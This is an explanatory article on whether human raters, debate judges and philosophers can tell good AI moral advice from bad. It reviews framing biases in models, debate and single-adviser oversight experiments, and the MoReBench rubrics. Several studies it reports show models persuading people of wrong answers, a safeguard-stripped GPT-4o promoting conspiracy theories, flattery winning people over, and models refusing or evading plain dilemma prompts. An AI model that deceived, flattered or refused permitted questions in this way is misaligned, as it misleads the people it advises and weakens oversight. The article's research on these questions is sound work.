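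These results give little support to a generous reading of the ratings. The passages that one group rated low, at 39.2, still shifted another group by nearly 18 points. It is encouraging that raters marked the egoistic advice down, and they were right to do so if keeping the promise is the right answer. Whether raters generally favour the better answer is easier to test on questions where the right answer is known. A developer who used a panel to screen out bad advice would learn what people dislike, but not how the advice affects someone who reads it before making a decision.

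Neither the ratings nor the persuasion shows that anyone weighed the reasons. People who already believed in keeping promises could have given the altruistic advice its 78.9 after skimming the rest, and a recommendation without reasons was enough to persuade people. Ratings did respond to the reasons in Study 3, where AdviceAI scored highest with GPT-4o's reasons, lower with the restatement and lowest with the absurd reasons. People who saw GPT-4o's reasons were also more likely to say that the reasons had made them rethink. Still, a person can give a text credit for containing reasons without checking whether they are any good.

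These comparisons are all between group averages. In Study 1, individual ratings of the egoistic advice varied widely, and the people whose verdicts it changed may have been the ones who liked it. The article doesn't report how each person's rating related to their own change of verdict. Approval and persuasion could therefore be correlated within a group, even though the experiments raised one without the other.

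The experiments were also brief. Participants read four sentences about an imaginary person's problem and answered at once. In Studies 2 and 3 they answered the same question before and after the advice, so they probably guessed that the researchers were looking for a change. Landes and colleagues think the effects may be short-lived, since people who don't take in the reasons have little to remember. In the donation experiment by Maier and colleagues, even a full conversation with GPT-5.5 didn't significantly change what people pledged. That experiment used a newer model in a different setting, so the results don't conflict, but small shifts on a slider may not carry over to decisions that require people to give something up.

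### The same question in different words

Landes and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to argue for each side. Krügel and colleagues got opposite answers merely by rewording a question, and later work found a more regular effect of wording in other models. In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) tested GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 on pairs of questions that describe the same choice. The models tended to answer "no" whichever way the question was worded. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives the example of a roommate who needs help while you are on an important call. The question can be worded as "Do you leave the meeting to help?" or "Do you stay in the meeting rather than help?"

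On everyday dilemmas adapted from a Reddit forum, the average gap between "yes" and "no" was 4.6 percentage points for people and between 9.8 and 33.7 points for the four models. GPT-4o was an exception in an earlier version of the paper, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*. The models also strongly preferred inaction. On average, they chose the altruistic option 99.25 per cent of the time when it meant carrying on as before, but about half the time when it required action. People chose it about half the time in both cases.

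A rater who sees only one answer can't tell that a model's advice depends on how the question is worded. Suppose a model says "no" 60 per cent of the time, whether a brother asks "Should I tell my sister?" or "Should I keep this from my sister?" It then advises him to tell her 40 per cent of the time with the first wording and 60 per cent with the second. Each answer comes with sensible reasons and might win the approval of 80 out of 100 strangers. The fault shows only when answers to the two wordings are compared, so having more raters, or better ones, judge a single answer doesn't help. The brother is unlikely to notice it either, since he will probably ask only once.

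Maier told PsyPost that asking people how positively they evaluate a model's responses is not enough to detect or avoid such biases. Such ratings may also have helped cause them. In their last study, the researchers compared versions of Llama 3.1 and found both biases in the version Meta had fine-tuned as a chatbot, but not in the one without that training. Companies fine-tune chatbots partly on people's judgments of single answers, which would do little to make a model consistent from one wording to another. However, the comparison doesn't separate the effect of those judgments from that of the rest of the training.

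Not everyone accepts that the models' moral judgment is what changes. *The yes-no bias of large language models reflects answer order and wording* (2026) argues, as its title suggests, that the cause is the way researchers present the question. It describes any such effect with a small formula:

P = σ((θ ± m) / s)

σ is the function from the correction for style, and it turns a total into a probability. P can stand for the probability that the model recommends telling the sister. θ is then the model's underlying lean towards telling her, and m is how far the wording pushes that lean, up or down depending on which wording the user picks. The last term, s, sets how decisively the model turns a lean into a choice.

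With made-up values of 1 for both m and s, a model with a weak lean of 0.5 recommends telling her 82 per cent of the time with one wording and 38 per cent with the other. With a strong lean of 3, the figures are 98 and 88 per cent, so the model usually recommends telling her with either wording. Wording therefore matters most when the lean is weak. The lean is probably weak in close cases, which are the ones people usually need advice about.

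Whether the wording changes θ or only m matters a good deal to someone studying what a model values, but less to the brother, who gets the wrong answer either way. It might matter more to him whether models are steadier when they write four paragraphs than when an experiment demands a "yes" or a "no". This is possible, although ChatGPT was writing out its arguments in full when it contradicted itself for Krügel and colleagues.

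Other features of a prompt can matter as much. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) found that models' answers changed when the option labels changed from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)". In *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, Himmelreich (2026) repeated an earlier study, *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?*, with the GPT-4o version that Landes and colleagues used. GPT-4o said yes 14 per cent of the time when the prompt named the trolley problem and asked "Should I pull the lever?", and 99 per cent of the time when the prompt asked whether pulling the lever was morally permissible.

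These questions differ slightly, because an act can be permissible without being what a person should do. But GPT-4o also said yes every time when Himmelreich kept "Should I" and described the scenario in full. Most of the difference came from GPT-4o refusing or evading the original prompt. The newer reasoning models o3 and o3-mini, which work through a problem before replying, were more consistent on this dilemma, answering yes 86 to 100 per cent of the time under every wording. They were much less consistent on the bridge dilemma. o3-mini's rate of yes answers rose from 2 to 71 per cent when the prompt described the case, again largely because it stopped refusing.

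Himmelreich also ran the original lever prompt twice, nine days apart, on what OpenAI's system reported as the same version of GPT-4o. The share of yes answers fell from 30 to 14 per cent. A panel may therefore rate an answer that the model would be less likely to give a week later.

Researchers can look for this inconsistency without raters. They can put each dilemma to the model in both wordings and with the answer options in both orders, repeat each combination many times, and count how often the verdict changes. Himmelreich used 100 runs per combination and describes the cost as very low. For a newspaper letter, researchers would only need to add a closing line that asks either "Should I speak up?" or "Should I stay quiet?" If the verdict changes with that line, a panel's rating of one answer applies only to the version of the letter that produced it.

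## Two-sided persuasion tests where the right answer is known

When GPT-4o argues for keeping a promise and then for breaking it, people can disagree about which advice was better. On factual questions, researchers can check the advice against an answer key. Several teams have used factual questions for two-sided persuasion tests, in which equally capable advisers argue for opposite answers and researchers count how often people choose the wrong answer.

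### What one approval is worth

Let *a* be the share of raters who approve a well-argued right answer, and *b* the share who approve an equally well-argued wrong one. By Bayes' rule, one rater's approval multiplies the odds that the answer is right by a/b:

odds after the approval = odds before it × a/b

In the invented case of the brother's answer, raters approved the right answer 80 per cent of the time (a) and the wrong answer 60 per cent of the time (b). The ratio of a to b is 1.33, so approval raises an even chance that an answer is right to only about 57 per cent. If b were 10 per cent, the same approval would raise that chance to 89 per cent. A study that showed raters only the right answer would report 80 per cent approval in both cases and could not tell them apart.

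Disapproval multiplies the odds by (1 − a)/(1 − b), which here is 0.2/0.4, or a half. This lowers an even chance to 33 per cent, so with these figures a rater's disapproval is stronger evidence than a rater's approval.

Even a large panel's approval count can mislead, because a and b are averages over many problems. If every right answer won 80 approvals in 100 and every wrong one won 60, the count would tell them apart almost perfectly. But some wrong answers are easy to argue for and will win 80, and some right ones are unwelcome and will win 60.

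If true answers are easier to argue for, raters ought to benefit from that. Researchers would remove this benefit if they made the two answers "equally well-argued" by improving the arguments for the wrong one. Most experiments instead keep the adviser the same, with one model, or people from one group, arguing for whichever answer the researchers assign.

Most of these experiments also measure whether people end up choosing the adviser's answer, which is slightly different from measuring approval. The laptop experiments showed that the two measures can give different results.

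### Advisers who have read the story

The earliest of these tests come from research on how people could supervise AI systems that know more than they do. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) gave judges a hard comprehension question about a science-fiction story and two possible answers, but didn't let them read the story. In one version, called *consultancy*, the judge questioned a single adviser who had read it. The adviser argued for the right answer half the time and the wrong one otherwise, and the judge didn't know which. In the other version, two advisers debated, one for each answer. Advisers could show the judge short quotations from the story, which the software marked as genuine.

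Most of the human advisers came from New York University's debating team. Judges chose correctly 74 per cent of the time with one adviser and 84 per cent with a debate. Single advisers who argued for the wrong answer persuaded the judge 40 per cent of the time (b). Since overall accuracy with one adviser is the average of a and 1 − b, those who argued for the right answer must have succeeded about 88 per cent of the time (a), which makes a/b about 2.2.

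With GPT-4 in the same role, judges accepted its answer 74 per cent of the time when it was right and only 13 per cent when it was wrong, a ratio of nearly 6. Accuracy was no higher with debates between two copies of GPT-4 (78 per cent) than with a single copy (80 per cent), perhaps because there was little deception for an opponent to expose.

A few months later, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) ran a similar test in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, using both humans and language models as judges. The adviser was a stronger model, GPT-4-Turbo, which wrote 16 versions of each argument and used the one that a model rated most persuasive.

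| Judges | No adviser | One adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Language models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Khan and colleagues also varied how hard the advisers tried to persuade. They measured persuasiveness by how often the judge, here GPT-4-Turbo, accepted an adviser's answer, which requires no answer key. In debates, more persuasive advisers made the judge more accurate, because persuasiveness helped the adviser with the right answer more. With a single adviser, it helped wrong answers more than right ones, and accuracy fell. This is worrying for anyone who trains or selects models by asking people to rate one answer at a time. Michael and colleagues designed their single-adviser test as a worst case of reinforcement learning from human feedback.

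Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, extended the comparison to other tasks, using weaker language models in place of human judges. The judges did better with debate than with a single adviser on every task. Debate was clearly better than no adviser only when the advisers had read a text that the judge had not, and results on the other tasks were mixed. Raters of moral advice have usually read the same letter as the model, so their situation is closer to the tasks with mixed results.

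*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), a follow-up, tested human judges on claims about COVID-19, on which people already had opinions. Debates between AI advisers raised the judges' accuracy from 63.2 to 70.1 per cent, while a single adviser left it almost unchanged (61.4 before, 60.0 after). Among judges who began with mainstream beliefs, the single adviser lowered accuracy from 63.4 to 55.9 per cent. It also tended to make people more confident whether or not they were right.

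*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same position as the judge of a single adviser. Raters on an Ethicist panel are worse placed in one respect, because they can't ask the adviser anything. But real models don't argue for the wrong answer half the time. If an adviser is right nine times in ten, and a judge approves 80 per cent of right answers and 60 per cent of wrong ones, one approval raises a reader's confidence from 90 to about 92 per cent. Nearly all of that confidence comes from the adviser's record.

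### Persuasion towards right and wrong answers

Newer models are better than GPT-4 was at persuading people of wrong answers. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) had people take a ten-question quiz while chatting with Claude 3.5 Sonnet or with another person. They paid quiz takers for correct answers and human persuaders for successful persuasion. For each question, they told the persuader to argue for the right answer or the wrong one. Quiz takers chose the answer Claude argued for 88.6 per cent of the time when it was right and 45.7 per cent when it was wrong.

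The ratio of 1.9 partly reflects what quiz takers already knew. People who took the quiz alone got 70.2 per cent right, so they sided with the right answer about 2.4 times as often as with the wrong one. A person's choice after talking to Claude was therefore slightly weaker evidence of the truth than a choice made alone. The article's separate accuracy figures support this, since people with Claude scored about 69 per cent when averaged over its honest and dishonest advice. Among the features of language that might explain Claude's edge over human persuaders, Liu and colleagues found that the most consistent was its use of words such as "completely" and "totally", which fits the earlier evidence that confident wording hides errors.

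In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked people 30 two-option questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic. Each person then discussed five of them by text with an adviser. In the last of four experiments, the adviser was GPT-5 or another participant, and on the fifth question it always argued against the person's own answer. GPT-5 persuaded people 78 per cent of the time when it was right and 63 per cent when it was wrong, a difference that just missed statistical significance. Human advisers persuaded people 65 per cent of the time when they were right and 33 per cent when they were wrong.

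| Adviser and task | Right answer accepted (a) | Wrong answer accepted (b) | a/b | An even chance becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, story questions | 74% | 13% | 5.7 | 85% |
| Human debaters, story questions | About 88% | 40% | 2.2 | 69% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, quiz | 89% | 46% | 1.9 | 66% |
| People paid to persuade, quiz | 85% | 35% | 2.4 | 71% |
| GPT-5, reasoning questions | 78% | 63% | 1.2 | 55% |
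| Other participants, reasoning questions | 65% | 33% | 2.0 | 66% |

The tasks differ too much to read the rows for models as a decline from 2023 to 2026. The judges of the stories knew nothing about them, quiz takers often knew the answer, and the people who talked to GPT-5 had already committed to the opposite view. Comparisons within a task are safer, but even then the gap between GPT-5 and human advisers could be due to chance.

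Jones and colleagues found that people's confidence in their original answer mattered a good deal. They pooled the conversations with models in which the adviser's record couldn't have affected the comparison. Among people who were 50 per cent confident, the model persuaded about 83 per cent of those who were wrong and 82 per cent of those who were right. At 90 per cent confidence, it persuaded about 77 and 60 per cent. So people who were fairly sure could partly tell good advice from bad, while those who were unsure could hardly tell at all. Raters reading about a close moral dilemma are presumably more like the unsure group.

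Experience with an adviser helped people judge its advice only when they found out whether its earlier advice had been right. In the third experiment, people got advice on five questions, either in a conversation with GPT-4.5 or as a bare hint. The fifth piece of advice was always wrong, and it concerned a question the person had confidently answered correctly. Among those who had full conversations and learned the correct answer after each, 67 per cent accepted the wrong fifth answer if the adviser had been right four times, compared with 21 per cent if it had been wrong four times. Without feedback, the figures were 38 and 48 per cent, which was not a significant difference. Jones and colleagues remark that interpersonal questions may never get decisive feedback.

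On the earlier questions in the same experiment, people who received no feedback and initially disagreed with the adviser were persuaded 81 per cent of the time when it was right and 48 per cent when it was wrong. When the adviser gave only its answer, the figures were 25 and 32 per cent. This result was exploratory, but it suggests that discussion can help people spot a bad argument. The bridge experiments, which compared advice with and without arguments, gave little reason to expect this. Of the features the researchers coded in an adviser's opening message, only flattery predicted whether the person would be persuaded.

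Jones and colleagues cite two 2026 papers by Hackenburg and others, in which language models influenced people's political opinions as effectively as expert political consultants and debaters. Greater persuasive skill doesn't have to make people less accurate, since it could raise the share a more than the share b. But neither share can exceed 100 per cent, and as both approach it, their ratio approaches 1.

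### When the false side gets better marks

Few of these tests asked people to rate the arguments as well as act on them. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) is an exception. Across four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with a model that argued for or against it. An automated fact-check rated 91 per cent of the theories as false.

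A version of GPT-4o stripped of its safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale when it argued for the theory and lowered belief by 12.1 when it argued against it. Ordinary GPT-4o raised belief by 11.9 points and lowered it by 12.9. The sizes of the rise and fall did not differ significantly for either model.

The ratings favoured the false side. In the first experiment, people gave the arguments for the conspiracy theory 4.11 out of 5 for strength and the arguments against it 3.84. They also found the model that promoted it more informative and more collaborative, and the second experiment showed the same pattern. If a good mark counts as approval, b was larger than a, and learning that someone approved of the arguments should make a reader slightly *less* confident in them. Verdict match could account for this. Participants had picked theories that they found at least half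 credible, so the model arguing against one was contradicting them. (The paper also reports a pooled analysis of all four experiments in which the true side got the better marks, and it doesn't explain the conflict.)

Truth did have an advantage in other ways. In the first experiment, 16 per cent of people who heard the case against their theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7 per cent of those who heard the case for it. People were also more careful about what they would say in public. In the fourth experiment, they drafted social media posts before and after the conversation, and the case against the theory changed what they were willing to post much more than the case for it did. Raters of moral advice might likewise be more discriminating if researchers asked whether they would give the advice to a friend under their own name, which nobody seems to have tried.

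How often people accept wrong answers also depends on what a model will argue. When Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate claims, it raised belief in the theories by only 4.6 points, partly because it failed to argue for the theory in about 15 per cent of conversations. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 all shifted belief substantially in both directions. GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theory whatever its instructions, and left people believing it less. Arguing only for the right side protects users but doesn't make them better judges, and it is hard to extend to the brother's problem, because the model would first have to identify which side is right.

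### Substitutes for an answer key

The percentages in these experiments probably don't carry over to moral advice, because the experiments used stories that an adviser could quote and physics questions whose answers the experimenter could look up. Michael and colleagues warn that debate may work differently on ethical questions, and they note that their judges began with no strong opinion. Even with comprehension questions, their debaters marked about one in ten as wholly arguable, and the judge then had to guess what the question's author had in mind. Michael and colleagues add that with a real user, ambiguity has to be settled by the user's own values and goals, and a clever adviser could talk someone into a framing that works against them.

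b can probably also be high for moral advice when raters see only one side and don't know much about the question. To measure it, researchers need a substitute for the answer key.

Researchers could test raters on cases where nearly everyone agrees. For example, a model could argue that someone who finds a pensioner's purse should keep the money, and researchers could count how many raters approve. If many did, they would be poor judges of anything harder. Perhaps the nearest existing result is that the egoistic laptop advice was rated half as high as the altruistic advice, which is mildly reassuring.

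But a good score would show little about close dilemmas. Raters already know the answer to the purse question, so they can reject the bad advice just because its verdict differs from theirs. They are also very confident, and in the experiments by Jones and colleagues, the advantage of the truth nearly disappeared among less confident people. The ratio from easy cases is therefore best treated as an upper limit for close dilemmas. A consensus can also be mistaken, and raters who shared the mistake would then score well.

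**Errors planted in the advice.** A researcher who plants an error knows it is there without having to know the right verdict. Suppose the brother's letter says that he saw his sister's husband with another woman once, in a restaurant. One version of the advice reports this accurately, while another says that he has seen them together several times and concludes that the evidence is solid. If 80 per cent of raters approve the accurate version and 76 per cent approve the other, the ratio is 1.05, and the raters have hardly been checking the advice against the letter. The planted error can also be a logical one, such as arguing that his sister must want to know about an affair because most people would.

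The error has to matter to the recommendation, because a rater who notices a wrong date and still approves may be right to do so. The error also has to be subtler than the fortune-telling squirrels in the laptop experiment, which tested only whether people would reject obvious nonsense.

Planting errors in advice would test whether raters read closely and follow an argument, but not whether they weigh loyalty against candour sensibly, since advice can get every fact and inference right and still give too much weight to either. It also wouldn't test whether raters notice when advice misleads by leaving things out. In the conspiracy experiments, even the conversations with the most accurate claims raised belief in the theories by about 5 to 12 points. About half of the mistakes that judges of the science-fiction stories made with a single adviser involved key evidence they had failed to get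 out of it. So researchers should plant omissions too, for instance by dropping the sister's stated wish not to hear such news from family. Raters who see the whole letter would have a chance of noticing, unless the brother forgot to mention her wish in it.

**The advice-seeker's own later verdict** is the only one of the substitutes that comes from the person whose reflective endorsement is at stake. In a two-sided version, researchers would give some people in the brother's position the case for speaking and others the case for silence. They would then supply the facts and objections that each person's version left out, wait, and ask again whether that person approved of the advice. Researchers would estimate b from the people who later rejected the advice they had read, counting any approval they gave on the first day as mistaken.

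The conspiracy experiments include a quick version of this test. After the model had argued for a theory, a second conversation corrected its false claims. In the first experiment, belief then fell by 19.2 points, ending 5.8 points below where it had started. Approval given just after the first conversation would have poorly predicted what people thought half an hour later. People may have learned that the claims were false, but the drop below the starting level is a little suspicious, because they may instead have deferred to whichever adviser spoke last.

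A later verdict would show what this person came to accept, but not whether it was right. Luck can also affect it, as with any judgment made in hindsight. Researchers can lie about a conspiracy theory for ten minutes and then tell participants the truth, but they can't ethically send people home with randomly assigned advice if they believe some of it will damage a marriage. They could ethically randomize only where they were unsure which advice was better.

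### Equal approval on a balanced question

That restriction leads to an objection to the whole approach. Suppose a panel approves of telling the sister and of keeping quiet at the same rate, so that the ratio is 1. The raters may be too easily persuaded, or there may be a good case on each side, in which case fair-minded raters *should* approve both. A test on contested dilemmas would penalize them for doing so.

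Physics questions have right answers, so when unsure people accepted 83 per cent of right answers and 82 per cent of wrong ones, they were failing to tell them apart. On a moral question, a similar result could mean either that people missed the right answer or that there wasn't one, and the ratio alone isn't enough to tell which.

It would help to show both answers to a new group of raters. Both should come from the same model and be the same length, or raters may pick the better-written one. If the raters split evenly and describe the choice as close, the question is probably balanced, at least for them. If 85 per cent of them choose speaking, they have a preference that didn't show up when answers were rated singly. Researchers could also mix planted errors and questions with known answers in among the dilemmas. Raters who do well on these deserve the benefit of the doubt when they approve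 both sides of a hard case, although skill at spotting errors doesn't guarantee good ethical judgment.

Even if the objection is right and the raters are wise, their equal approval gives the brother no reason to speak rather than keep quiet. He could still learn from it that both are better than some third course, such as confronting the husband at a family dinner, if the panel rates that lower. A question that is balanced for strangers also may not be balanced for him, if he knows something about his sister that they don't.

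## Philosophers as judges of moral answers

If lay raters will approve a well-argued case for either side of a question, researchers could turn to moral philosophers, who analyze arguments for a living and may be harder to persuade. Too few clergy and academics rated GPT-4's answers to the Ethicist's letters to show whether training helps, but researchers have tested much larger groups of philosophers on moral dilemmas.

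### Order and wording

Lay people's judgments of moral cases often shift with details that should make no difference, such as the order in which they read the cases. Some philosophers reply that trained ethicists would be less affected, an argument that Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* calls the "expertise defense". Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, tested this and found order effects about as large in professional philosophers as in two comparison groups.

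For a second study, *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection* (2015), they recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Everyone judged the switch version of the trolley problem and a second version, in which someone has to push a person into the boxcar's path or drop him there through a trapdoor. People who read the switch case first rated throwing the switch 3.2 on average, on a scale from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad). People who had just read the other case rated it 4.2, about 0.6 standard deviations higher.

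Participants also chose between two plans for a disaster. In one version, a disease threatens 800 people. The first plan would certainly save 200 of them, and the second has a one in four chance of saving everybody. Some participants read how many people would be saved and others read how many would die, although the outcomes described were the same.

| What participants did | Group | One version | The other version |
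|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the gamble | Philosophers | 32% ("saved") | 79% ("die") |
| Chose the gamble | Other academics | 43% ("saved") | 83% ("die") |
| Rated both trolley cases the same | Professors specializing in ethics | 26% (switch case first) | 56% (switch case second) |
| Rated both trolley cases the same | Other philosophers | 42% (switch case first) | 52% (switch case second) |

So at least 47% of philosophers would have chosen differently if the wording had been different, and at least 30% of ethics specialists would have compared the trolley cases differently if the order had been reversed. The specialists' larger shift may be due to chance, since only 99 of them gave usable answers. Philosophers who said they already had stable views or expertise on these problems shifted about as much as the rest.

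People's choices in the disaster cases might have been reasonable. If they take "200 will be saved" to mean at least 200, and "600 will die" to mean at least 600, it makes sense to gamble only in the second case. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that people should then have read the second disaster they saw in the same way, but their choices shifted towards the option favoured by the wording they had seen first.

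Half of the participants were told to think of arguments on both sides and of other ways to describe each case, and had to wait 15 seconds before answering. They took about twice as long as the others, but order and wording affected them just as much. However, thinking alone about a trolley problem for a minute or so falls well short of reflective endorsement.

Some findings are more favourable to philosophers. The doctrine of double effect holds that it is worse to harm someone as a means of saving others than as a side effect. In 2012, 62 per cent of philosophers accepted it after one order of cases and 46 per cent after the other, but in 2015 the order made no clear difference to their views on it. Joachim Horvath and Alex Wiegmann later tested expert ethicists and lay people for five well-known biases. The ethicists did slightly better in some cases but were not immune, and Horvath and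 Wiegmann concluded that the advantage was too small to support the usual expertise defence.

Philosophers in these studies gave their own verdicts rather than rating advice, but a panel of ethicists would probably have similar weaknesses. Researchers can average out order effects by shuffling the letters for each panellist, but not the effects of wording, because each advice-seeker writes only one letter. If the brother writes that he could "spare" his sister the news, a philosopher may lean towards silence more than if the letter said "hide".

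### Skill in analysis and authority over verdicts

Philosophers debated moral expertise long before these experiments. In *Moral Experts* (1972), Peter Singer argued that someone who understands moral concepts and arguments, and has time to gather facts and think, should reach sound conclusions more often than someone who lacks these advantages. That seems plausible, but a trained panellist who spends four minutes on a letter lacks the time and the facts.

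David Archard disagreed in *Why Moral Philosophers Are Not and Should Not Be Moral Experts* (2011). He argued that modern moral theories ultimately rest on common-sense morality, which ordinary people already know how to use. He gave little weight to the common objection that philosophers disagree too much to be experts. He added that even if philosophers have some limited expertise, they should not want others to defer to it, for reasons of autonomy and democracy.

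John-Stewart Gordon replied to Archard in *Moral Philosophers Are Moral Experts!* (2014). One possible answer to Archard is that people can share a starting point without being equally good at reasoning from it. Linguists, for example, rely on native speakers' judgments and can still point out an ambiguity that most speakers miss, although they can't overrule speakers about which sentences sound natural.

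A philosopher might help the brother in a similar way. She could show him that he has assumed his sister wants to know about the affair only because most people would. This analytical skill doesn't give her the authority to decide how much his sister's stated wishes should count against candour. The evidence fits this distinction fairly well. Philosophers' verdicts were unsteady, but Schwitzgebel and Cushman also cite earlier work by Deanna Kuhn in which philosophy graduate students were much better than schoolteachers and other groups at evaluating arguments and evidence.

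### Learning verdicts from one ethicist

MedEthEx, a prototype medical adviser that Michael Anderson, Susan Leigh Anderson and Chris Armen described in 2006, relies on an ethicist's verdicts. It advises health workers whether to accept a patient's refusal of a recommended treatment or try again to change the patient's mind. The system uses numbers to represent how far each option satisfies or violates the duties to respect the patient's autonomy, avoid harm and do good, then searches for a general rule that reproduces the ethicist's verdicts on a few training cases.

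The rule it found was to challenge a patient's refusal if the decision is not fully autonomous and accepting it would either violate the duty to avoid harm or *severely* violate the duty to do good. Anyone can read this rule and argue with it, which they can't do with an average rating of 4.92.

But suppose two ethicists disagree about a patient whose anxiety has affected her decision and who stands to lose a moderate benefit. The first would accept her refusal, and the second would try again. A system that learns from the first ethicist keeps the word "severely" in its rule, and one that learns from the second drops it. Each system might then match all of its own ethicist's later verdicts, but that perfect score would not show that the ethicist was right.

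Training on both ethicists' verdicts doesn't solve the problem, because no rule can give two answers to the same case. The designers could choose one ethicist, go with a majority, or use a formal method for combining expert opinions. They could also keep only the cases on which ethicists agree, but people don't usually need advice about those. Philosophers often disagree even on much-discussed questions. In Schwitzgebel and Cushman's 2015 study, only about 60 per cent of the philosophers accepted the doctrine of double effect.

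### Scoring the analysis

Philosophers can contribute their analytical skill to a benchmark, or standard test for AI models, without giving a verdict. For *MoReBench*, Chiu, Lee and colleagues (2025) recruited 53 experts in moral philosophy, about two thirds of whom had doctorates. For each of 1,000 dilemmas, one expert wrote a *rubric*, a list of weighted criteria for scoring an answer, and another revised it. In about three fifths of the dilemmas a person wants advice, and in the rest an AI system has to act.

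In one dilemma, the leader of a Himalayan expedition must decide whether to press on for the sake of medical research after Alex, the most reliable climber, shows early signs of altitude sickness. The rubric has 20 criteria with weights between −3 and +3. One criterion, with a weight of +3, is that the answer considers whether sickness in the strongest climber could mean danger for the others. The scoring works as follows:

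1. A language model, GPT-oss-120b, reads the answer and one criterion and says whether the answer meets it.
2. An answer earns the weight of each positive criterion it meets. It also earns the weight of each negative criterion it avoids, such as recommending that the team leave Alex behind with a colleague.
3. The score is the weight earned as a share of the total, which is 51 for this rubric.

An answer that overlooks the danger to the other climbers therefore loses 3 points out of 51, or about 6 per cent.

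The rubric shows that experts have blind spots too. Three of its criteria, together worth 9 points, nearly reward an answer three times for saying that safety conflicts with research. None covers what Alex wants to do, or whether he is too confused to decide.

The scoring model also makes mistakes. Chiu and colleagues compared its decisions with those of human experts and found an agreement score of about 76, where 100 would be perfect. GPT-5 scored 77 but cost about 80 times as much.

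Rubrics do seem to avoid favoring answers for the verdict they reach. For 30 of the dilemmas, experts wrote careful arguments for opposite verdicts, and the two sets of arguments averaged 0.53 and 0.55 out of 1. With so few cases, a modest bias could have gone unnoticed, but nobody has published a comparable check for the Ethicist panels. The similar averages also mean that the rubrics can't show which verdict is better, and the experts didn't design them to do that.

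Length is a bigger problem, because a longer answer has more chances to meet a criterion. Chiu and colleagues therefore report a second score, which divides the first by the average answer length in thousands of characters. The correction is harsh enough that a model earning 70 per cent of the weight with answers averaging 2,000 characters drops to 35, behind a model earning 40 per cent with answers averaging 1,000.

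Chiu and colleagues focused on the reasoning that models write before they answer. GPT-5's reasoning met 85 per cent of the criteria about avoiding harmful advice, but only 52 per cent of those about weighing considerations against each other. They also found almost no relation between models' scores and their rankings in users' votes on Chatbot Arena. This suggests that the models users prefer are not necessarily the ones that reason most carefully, but the evidence is limited because the comparison covered only about 14 models and most of the reasoning is hidden from the users who vote.

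### When models write the rubrics

In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) argue that the benchmark makes models look worse than they are. They point out that a good answer doesn't have to mention everything relevant, while a rubric is meant to list it all. So they gave models the experts' task of writing a rubric for each dilemma. GPT-oss-120b then checked whether each human criterion made the same point as something in the model's rubric.

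| Model | Human criteria captured by the model's rubric | Score of its open answers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0% | 70.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0% | 68.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6% | 71.9% |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 86.2% | 53.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 85.7% | 54.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 83.1% | 58.4% |
| LLaMA 3.2 3B | 81.2% | 54.4% |

(Both columns use the criteria's weights and cover the same 100 dilemmas.)

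Zhu and Lazar conclude that models can identify most of the considerations that experts list, but leave many of them out when they write an ordinary answer. The last four rows make this less convincing, because those models are tiny by current standards and captured nearly as much as the leading ones. Perhaps even a tiny model can identify what matters in a dilemma, or perhaps the matching was so lenient that almost any list of 20 sensible points would have done well. Researchers could find out by matching each human rubric against a model's rubric for a *different* dilemma. If that still captured, say, 60 per cent, most of the 89 per cent would be little evidence that models can identify what matters in a particular dilemma.

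Zhu and Lazar also compared the criteria using software that converts each one into a string of numbers, with similar numbers for similar meanings. By this cruder measure, only 53.5 per cent of the human points had a close match in the models' rubrics, much lower than the earlier figure. They warn that the software compares moral content poorly, which is probably true, but the gap between the two figures shows how much the result depends on what counts as a match.

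It would also help to know how much of one philosopher's rubric another would capture without having seen it. If two philosophers typically captured 70 per cent of each other's criteria, 89 per cent would be remarkable. MoReBench has no independent rubrics to compare, because the second expert edited the first one's draft.

The models' rubrics contained more than twice as many points that the experts had missed as the experts' rubrics contained that the models had missed. In one dilemma, a music journalist must decide whether to write about a beloved band after allegations against its singer. GPT-5.4's rubric mentioned that the journalist's lifelong devotion to the band could bias the decision, and the expert's mentioned that the other band members might be blameless. Both are good points. But nearly half of the points found only in the models' rubrics concerned framing and practical wisdom,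 such as connecting the reasoning to the conclusion, and the two sides had about the same number of unique points about consequences. The models' lists were also sometimes much longer. In one sample, GPT-5.4 averaged 36 criteria per dilemma and the experts averaged 23.

### The generality rule

Zhu and Lazar's other argument is about the wording of the human criteria. Under the benchmark's instructions, experts were to write criteria that most good answers would meet, not ones that belong to a single line of argument. GPT-5.4 checked all 11,450 criteria in the 500 public dilemmas against this rule and rewrote those that failed, and Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed the changes. This process changed 5,043 criteria, or 44 per cent. Under the new wording, the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

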